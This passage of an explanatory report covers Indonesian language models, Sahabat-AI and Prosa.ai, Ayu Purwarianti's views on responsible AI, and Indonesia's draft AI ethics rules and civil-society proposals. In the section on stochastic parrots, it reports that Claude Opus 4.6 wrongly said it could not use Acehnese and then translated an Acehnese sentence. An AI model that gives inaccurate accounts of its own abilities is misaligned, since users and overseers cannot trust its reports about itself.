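| Indonesian | 63.4 | 64.2 | 57.2 |
| Javanese | 56.5 | 64.4 | 56.5 |
| Sundanese | 49.2 | 54.9 | 47.5 |

The local training raised scores by less than a point in Indonesian but by eight points in Javanese and nearly six in Sundanese. The smaller Sahabat-AI model did no better than an unmodified Gemma 2 in any of the three languages. The developers ran these tests themselves, on models from 2024, but the results agree with Aji and Cohn's for Javanese, where both local training and a better starting model raised the scores.

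The government has taken up the sovereignty argument too. In February 2026, the communications ministry and Indosat launched a Sahabat-AI phone app, which the minister, Meutya Hafid, called "truly Indonesian" and a step towards digital sovereignty. The app can switch between different types of model, according to Tarre's *Indonesia launches Sahabat-AI app to drive local AI* (2026), so it is unclear how much it relies on the Indonesian model. GoTo has continued to release models. The latest, released in October 2026, has 27 billion parameters and covers Indonesian and four regional languages, according to The Jakarta Post's *GoTo unveils open-source local language AI model at Bali Tech Week* (2026), a sponsored article.

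### Adapting foreign models

In *Speaking in Code*, Noor and Kanitroj (2025) counted 35 language models made for Southeast Asia between 2020 and 2024. Most, like Sahabat-AI, were adapted from existing models, mainly because training from scratch takes so much computing power and data. AI Singapore was an exception at first, training the original SEA-LION from scratch, partly so that it could use only text free of copyright. But it built the second version on Meta's Llama 3 and the third on Gemma 2. If a programme with Singapore's state funding found it better to adapt foreign models, an Indonesian start-up could hardly do otherwise.

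Noor and Kanitroj warned, however, that local developers who adapt existing models come to depend on the large companies and inherit any biases in the original model, often without knowing what text it was trained on. This weakens Sinha's argument about bias, since his own product started from an American model. Noor and Kanitroj still saw value in adaptation, because engineers who have done it are better informed when they negotiate with foreign suppliers. They also asked whether some of the money would be better spent teaching the region's languages to people rather than to computers.

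Purwarianti and her colleagues built some of the Cendol models on Llama 2, so she is not on the opposite side of this argument. She differs from the promoters of Sahabat-AI in her concern for small local companies, which a locally hosted model does not help on its own.

### Does sovereignty need local companies?

Hammam made the simplest case for local hosting when he called Korika Chat a tangible manifestation of Indonesia's digital sovereignty. VOI reported that organisations could run it on their own servers and so would no longer depend on foreign vendors. Local hosting lets organisations keep sensitive documents in the country, and a foreign company cannot switch off a model that is already running on an Indonesian server. Telecoms companies have an interest in defining sovereignty as local hosting, because they sell the servers. Telecompaper's *Telkom launches sovereign digital technology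 platforms, targets 1GW AI data centre capacity* (2026) reports that the state-controlled operator Telkom launched a group of "sovereign" products in October 2026, including data centres and AI models.

But hosting does not remove dependence on foreign technology. Sahabat-AI runs on NVIDIA processors, and in December 2026 Meutya was preparing a response to new American restrictions on exports of AI chips and servers (Prayoga, 2026, *Komdigi Buka Peluang Investasi AI, GoTo dan Telkomsel Sudah Kembangkan Teknologi Ini*). Indosat is also mostly foreign-owned, with Ooredoo and CK Hutchison together holding 65.6 percent and the Indonesian government 9.6 percent. Prosa.ai's ownership was probably more Indonesian than Indosat's.

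Hosting a model also does not give a country the people to build the next one. Sinha himself told Gordon that a country could never become sovereign without human capital. People acquire these skills partly at small companies, which is the best reason for anyone who wants sovereignty to care about Purwarianti's complaint. But it is not clear that Indonesia lost such skills when Prosa.ai ended. An Indonesian group bought its technology, and by her account most of its former staff found good work. Indonesia is more likely to lose projects with little commercial value, such as NusaDialogue. GLAIR describes a business centred on finance, insurance and other regulated industries, and nothing in that description suggests that it will collect conversations in Buginese, as NusaDialogue did.

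### Would public money have saved Prosa.ai?

Purwarianti's complaint about the state implies that more help would have made a difference to the company, though she did not say that a subsidy would have saved it. The government never promised to create a market for Indonesian models. At the signing in November 2023, the deputy communications minister, Nezar Patria, said the government would not require businesses to use the planned Indonesian LLM, which he saw as an alternative to ChatGPT, according to VOI's *Indonesian LLM From BRIN, CORIKA, GDP Venture, And AI Singapore*. That was sensible, since a requirement would have made every other Indonesian company put up with the model's weaknesses. The decision also left the government free to buy Indonesian products for its own offices.

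It did so to some extent. After the anti-hoax chatbot, Prosa.ai worked on FaktaIklim, a chatbot backed by the state weather agency that counters false claims about climate change. Neither project kept the company independent, but the value of the contracts is unknown, and two chatbots do not amount to steady orders. If courts, councils and ministries had regularly bought transcription, the company would have earned revenue and other buyers would have seen that the product worked. This seems the form of help most likely to have mattered, and Rafiqspace.ai's customers show that the demand exists.

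A subsidy for servers would probably have done less. Sahabat-AI has the ministry's public support and a parent company that made about $320 million in profit in 2025, but Sinha admitted to Gordon that his team "don't know how" to make a business case for it. He was confident that one would emerge, and described the model as closer to a public service for now. GoTo can at least use Sahabat-AI in its voice assistant, Dira, which Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2* says is available to the 38 million monthly users of GoTo's payment app. Prosa.ai had no such business to cover its costs, so cheaper servers would have kept it running longer without bringing in customers.

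The government is now responding by looking for investors. Prayoga reported that the ministry arranged about 900 business meetings at a technology fair in Bali in October 2026, and that another event brought together 81 start-ups and 45 investors. The government is also exploring joint investments between foreign partners and Danantara, Indonesia's sovereign wealth fund, in data centres, networks and AI. Meutya said that foreign investment should create good jobs, transfer technology and help local companies grow. These efforts came too late for Prosa.ai. They address the shortage of capital that Purwarianti described, but not Indonesian customers' reluctance to buy from companies like hers.

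## Her view of responsible AI and Indonesia's rules for it

Purwarianti gave her fullest public account of responsible AI in *AI For Humanity*, her August 2025 lecture. LSPR, a communications institute in Jakarta, hosts the slides, and she probably spoke at its AI festival that month. About a quarter of the slides are a plan for talking to the public about AI, possibly because of the audience.

### The argument of the lecture

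Purwarianti began by explaining how developers build generative AI. They gather data and use a learning algorithm to train a model on them. She concluded that the model is not value-free (*bebas nilai*), because the data are not, and that it can be wrong, because the data can contain errors. Web text about marriage, for instance, reflects its writers' opinions of what a marriage should be, and a model that learns to continue such text will tend to produce text with similar opinions.

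She then used the slogan "Indonesia Emas 2045" to show how a model writes one word at a time. Each prediction depends on all the words before it, so the probability of the whole slogan is a product:

P(Indonesia Emas 2045) = P(Indonesia) × P(Emas | Indonesia) × P(2045 | Indonesia Emas)

The vertical bar means "given". The last factor is close to 1 because Indonesian writers rarely follow "Indonesia Emas" with any other year. Software could predict the year correctly without understanding the government's programme or what a year is.

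She put the English words "Stochastic Parrot" beside the finished slogan. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues coined the phrase in 2021 for a program that strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. Purwarianti did not define it on her slides, but since it follows directly from the slogan, she probably meant much the same, that the model reproduces patterns from its data and a fluent answer does not prove understanding.

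### Other sources of values and errors

Both of her conclusions are right, but data are only part of the cause. After training a model on large amounts of text, developers usually train it again on sample answers and people's ratings of its replies. They also write rules about what it should refuse and how it should treat disputed subjects. Two companies could start with the same training text and end up with models that answer a question about religion quite differently.

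In *Kertas Posisi Masyarakat Sipil*, a civil-society position paper on Indonesia's AI roadmap, Pamungkas, kristin and Desyana (2025) argued more broadly that every system reflects its creators' values and assumptions as well as the biases in its training data. If so, collecting more Indonesian text, as Purwarianti has long urged, changes only some of what shapes a model's answers. People in Indonesia would also have to take part in the later training, or at least know what rules the developer had applied.

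A model can also make errors when its training data is accurate. Suppose only one web page gives the birth date of a minor district official, and the date is correct. It appears too rarely for the model to learn it, but when someone asks, a plausible date may still be a likelier continuation than "I don't know". Models also make errors because they pick words at random, according to each word's probability. If a model gave "2045" a probability of 95 percent and spread the rest over other years, it would produce a wrong year one time in twenty, even if no writer had ever made that mistake. Cleaning the data would therefore not be enough. Developers also have to train models to say when they don't know something, or connect them to documents where they can look it up.

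None of this refutes the lecture. Purwarianti wrote that faulty data can make a model wrong, not that nothing else can.

### The "stochastic parrot" in 2026

The label is now less accurate than the argument around it. By late 2026, AI systems had solved long-open problems in mathematics, with proofs that computers could check, and often finished programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Nobody had written those proofs before, so the models could not simply have been repeating them. A model delivers its answer by predicting one word at a time, but this sets no simple limit on the calculation behind each word. Developers also reward models for correct solutions in mathematics and programming, which is a different goal from predicting the most likely continuation of web text.

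Whether any of this amounts to understanding is a separate and partly philosophical question, but the label is still a fair warning against trusting fluency. Claude Opus 4.6 confidently but wrongly answered that it could not use Acehnese, then translated an Acehnese sentence.

"Parrot" is a misleading guide to what AI can do, though. People who think of AI as a parrot will look out for false sentences and could miss costly errors in what it does. In Antara News' *Indonesia urges strict AI risk mitigation in finance, healthcare* (2026), the deputy communications minister, Nezar Patria, was worried about AI agents in banks with the authority to make decisions and act on them. He warned that an error there could cause heavy losses or even wider economic chaos. A reader can check a doubtful sentence before using it, but the money may be gone before anyone checks an agent's transfer.

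### Her principles and her advice to the public

Purwarianti proposed human-centred AI as the answer to these faults. It aims to improve human well-being and should be transparent, explainable and accountable, fair and inclusive, safe and secure, and under human control. She did not rank these principles or say what to do when they conflict. For example, publishing how a fraud detector works would make it more transparent but less secure, because fraudsters could use the information to evade it. Human control is the principle most relevant to Nezar's bank agents, but she did not specify in the slides who should have that control or when a person should step in.

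The communication plan that follows is more specific about its aim, which is to build public trust, awareness and active participation. The first three of its four messages are that AI is a tool that serves people and makes tasks easier and faster, that human-centred AI follows the principles above, and that people need to know AI's risks and limitations. The fourth, which makes the public partly responsible for safety, is that people should use AI properly and ethically to manage the risks and get the most benefit.

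She had given similar advice when ChatGPT was new. Permana reported her remarks in *The Future of ChatGPT According to an ITB AI Expert*, which is undated but apparently from 2023, since ChatGPT could then handle only text. She thought it would be a pity not to use a tool that sped up people's work so much, and she wanted universities to teach students to use it well. She expected chatbots to eventually accept and produce images, audio and video, which they now do. She worried about deepfake videos of politicians, because anyone could use one to smear a person who had taken no part in it.

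She also said that users must check ChatGPT's answers and not treat them as a primary source. In the English article, she calls the answers "prohibitive", which makes little sense and is probably a mistranslation of "probabilistic". If so, she was already making the point she later illustrated with the slogan.

The advice to check a chatbot's answers is sound when people can follow it. A lawyer can look up a statute that a chatbot cites, but a farmer who asks about a pesticide dose may have nothing to check the answer against, especially in Buginese. Pamungkas and colleagues set a stricter test, under which generative AI is safe only if its errors do no harm and the user can tell whether the output is right. Public education helps people judge the output, but it can't make every user an expert.

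ITB's AI Center (Pusat AI ITB), which Purwarianti used to head, has gone further than she did in the lecture. In undated slides titled *Ethics and Responsibility in AI Development*, the center called for regular ethical audits of AI systems and for regulation that makes ethical practice compulsory. The slides don't name a speaker, so they are evidence of the center's position but not of hers.

### The ethics chapter and the 2023 circular

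Indonesia's official principles look much like Purwarianti's, but the government has been slow to give them legal force. Stranas KA, drafted by BPPT, has a chapter on ethics and policy, divided into strategic issues and proposed programmes, that includes a framework for studying the law on AI. The drafters wanted the country's AI ethics to be based on Pancasila, which Purwarianti did not mention in her slides. She worked on the talent chapter, so the ethics chapter is not a record of her views.

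In his foreword, the research minister wrote that future AI laws and regulations could refer to the strategy. In his own foreword, Hammam Riza listed the readiness of rules on ethical use among the country's main challenges. Three years later, the communications minister issued the first official text devoted to AI ethics, Circular 9 of 2023. Nandini, who drafts legislation for the ministry, discussed the circular in *Telaah Untuk Pertanyaan Regulasi Kecerdasan Artifisial*, an undated reply to a student's questions. Nandini wrote that it carries no sanctions and stands outside Indonesia's hierarchy of laws, and that officials chose a circular because it was quick and flexible and could fill the gap while they prepared binding rules.

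Damanik (2025), in *Masa Depan AI Indonesia*, listed the circular's nine principles at the LSPR festival. A later official wording comes from Ramzy M., of the digital-rights group SAFEnet, who in 2026 quoted the definition of AI ethics in rules that the ministry was drafting. Side by side with Purwarianti's list, they show broad agreement and a few gaps:

| Subject | Purwarianti's lecture | 2023 circular | Draft ethics rules |
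|---|---|---|---|
| People | Human well-being | Humanity | Not named |
| Openness | Transparent, explainable | Transparency | Transparent |
| Responsibility | Accountable | Credibility and accountability | Responsible |
| Fair treatment | Fair, inclusive | Inclusivity, accessibility | Fair |
| Safety | Safe and secure | Security | Security |
| Human control | Under human control | Not named | Human oversight |
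| Personal data | Not named | Personal data protection | Privacy |
| Environment | Not named | Sustainable development and environment | Not named |
| Creative work | Not named | Intellectual property | Not named |

Privacy is the most noticeable omission from her list, though one lecture to a general audience is weak evidence that she considers it unimportant. The agreement on the other items is also not very informative, because almost nobody argues for unfair or unaccountable AI. The disputes are over who must do what, by when, and with what penalty.

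### The roadmap and the draft ethics regulation

The ministry responded by drafting two presidential regulations, one for a national AI roadmap for 2026 to 2029 and one on AI ethics. Presidential regulations are binding but rank below statutes passed by parliament. Nandini, a ministry official, wrote that the ministry was drafting the ethics regulation because Indonesia still had no national, systematic guide to AI ethics, in effect conceding that neither the 2020 chapter nor the 2023 circular had provided one.

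She also explained that the roadmap is meant to adjust the direction of Stranas KA after five years of rapid change, especially the arrival of generative AI. The government is therefore revising the strategy and has not formally dropped it. Damanik's slides show that by August 2025 the five priority fields had become ten, with additions such as housing, finance, and arts and the creative economy. Language technology, the subject of most of Purwarianti's work, was still not a field of its own.

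Nezar defended the roadmap's five-year span in Antara News' *AI Roadmap designed for 5-year period to track tech change* (2026). He said that if the government fixed its policy for as long as ten years, it might not be able to change the rules quickly enough. That is a good argument, and it counts against Stranas KA, which covers 25 years.

The roadmap also has a practical purpose. *Indonesia plans to embed AI in key programs* (Widianto, 2026) reported that, to promote economic growth, ministries and regional governments were to adopt AI in the president's priority programmes, including a $15 billion free-meals programme. The state would become a large user of AI while it was still writing the ethics rules.

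Progress towards a signature has been slow. The ministry had planned to launch the roadmap in July 2025. In June 2026, the communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called for urgent AI-specific rules (Antara News, *Minister highlights urgency of specific AI laws for Indonesia*, 2026). Later that month, Juwita (2026) reported in *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch* that the ministry had sent both drafts to the State Secretariat, which handles documents for the president. The drafts set out broad principles. The government also hoped to attract investment in talent and infrastructure, which presumably gave American technology companies some leverage.

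Four months later the rules were still not in force. Meutya said on 19 October that the government was preparing a regulation and a roadmap, according to Antara News' *Indonesia must determine its own AI development pace* (2026). On 30 October, Nezar's ministry described the roadmap and the ethics guidelines as still in preparation. Nezar said that until they are ready, Indonesia relies on existing law, mainly the law on electronic information and transactions and the 2022 law on personal data protection. There is no evidence that the president signed either regulation over the next five weeks, so both were probably still drafts in early December 2026.

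CNN Indonesia's *Antisipasi Serangan Agen AI, Komdigi Siapkan Regulasi* (2026) reported on 12 November that the ministry was also preparing regulation against attacks by AI agents and working with the national cyber agency. It is not clear whether this would be a third regulation or an addition to the ethics draft.

Opinions outside the government differ on this approach. Heru Sutadi, who directs a technology policy institute, thought the direction was sound in Antara News' *Indonesia's AI policies align with global trends, observer says* (2026), but said the country still had to turn its principles into technical standards, audits and everyday practice. The Jakarta Post's editorial board objected to the legal form. In *Safeguarding Indonesia's AI future* (2026), it called reliance on executive orders and decrees alone "fundamentally insufficient" for a technology this consequential. Even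 if parliament passed a statute, inspectors would still need the technical standards Heru called for.

### What civil-society groups want

Pamungkas and colleagues wrote their paper with contributions from 17 organisations, including the Alliance of Independent Journalists and SAFEnet. Windy Gambetta, a lecturer from Purwarianti's school at ITB, was one of its two expert reviewers. Pamungkas and colleagues base their proposals on human rights. They ask for legally binding rules, voluntary self-assessment by companies, and a way for people who are harmed to obtain redress. They also want companies to examine in advance how a system might violate people's rights.

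Their examples show why public education is not enough. Women who earn their living through apps have had their accounts suspended, partly because face recognition was worse at recognising them. Hiring software can screen out disabled applicants by comparing them with a company's past employees. These people did not use AI carelessly, and many applicants would never learn that a program had rejected them. They need someone with the power to reverse the decision. Purwarianti's principles of fairness and accountability imply that they should get help, but the communication plan includes no procedure for getting it.

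Ramzy M. tried to write such a procedure in 2026, as proposed amendments to the ministry's draft ethics rules. The draft lets users complain to the company or to a director general at the ministry, but defines a user as someone who operates the system directly. A rejected job applicant would therefore fall outside it. The amendments would open complaints to anyone whom the system affects, and would add these duties:

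- The company acknowledges a complaint within 24 hours, gives a substantive reply within ten working days and resolves it within 30 days, with one possible extension of 30 days.
- It reports a serious incident, such as a death or widespread disruption of public services, to the ministry within 72 hours, without waiting for a complaint.
- It keeps records for at least five years, covering the time, input, output, model version and the person in charge of oversight.
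- Where a decision has legal effects or seriously affects someone's life, AI output may be only one of its grounds. The person can ask for human review and must receive a written answer with reasons within 14 days.

This is much closer to a workable definition of "accountable" and "controlled by humans" than anything in the lecture or the circular. A named person would have to be competent and authorised to overturn the decision, and an investigator could use the records to find out what had happened.

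The case for it rests partly on a count of 123 incidents affecting 162 people since 2022. EngageMedia, the digital-rights organisation that published both papers, compiled the count by monitoring the media. It is a rough guide because it leaves out harms that no journalist covered and uses "incident" in a broad sense. Ramzy M. also cites an alleged leak of data on 58 million students, which may have come from an ordinary security hole in a school database and had no obvious connection with AI.

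The proposals would also have drawbacks. Five years of stored inputs and outputs would include many private conversations, so thieves could target the records. The duties would also apply to everyone involved in an AI system's life cycle, from a global company to a start-up the size of Prosa.ai. Google can staff a complaints desk that replies within a day, but a small company might struggle to do so, and Purwarianti has already complained that the state treats start-ups like any other company. Lighter rules for small firms with low-risk products would address this while keeping the right to human review.

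### Questions on which she has taken no public position

Purwarianti does not appear to have said publicly whether AI rules should be legally binding, or what she thinks of the two draft regulations, compulsory audits or the civil-society proposals. Her emphasis on public understanding is compatible with voluntary guidelines and equally with strict law, since people need to know their rights in order to use them.

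She has also made no known statement on catastrophic risk, the possibility that advanced AI could cause mass deaths or escape human control. Her principles include "safe and secure" and "controlled by humans", but people use those words whether they fear such a catastrophe or dismiss it. She has herself named more immediate risks: biased or mistaken answers, political deepfakes and the loss of jobs to automation.
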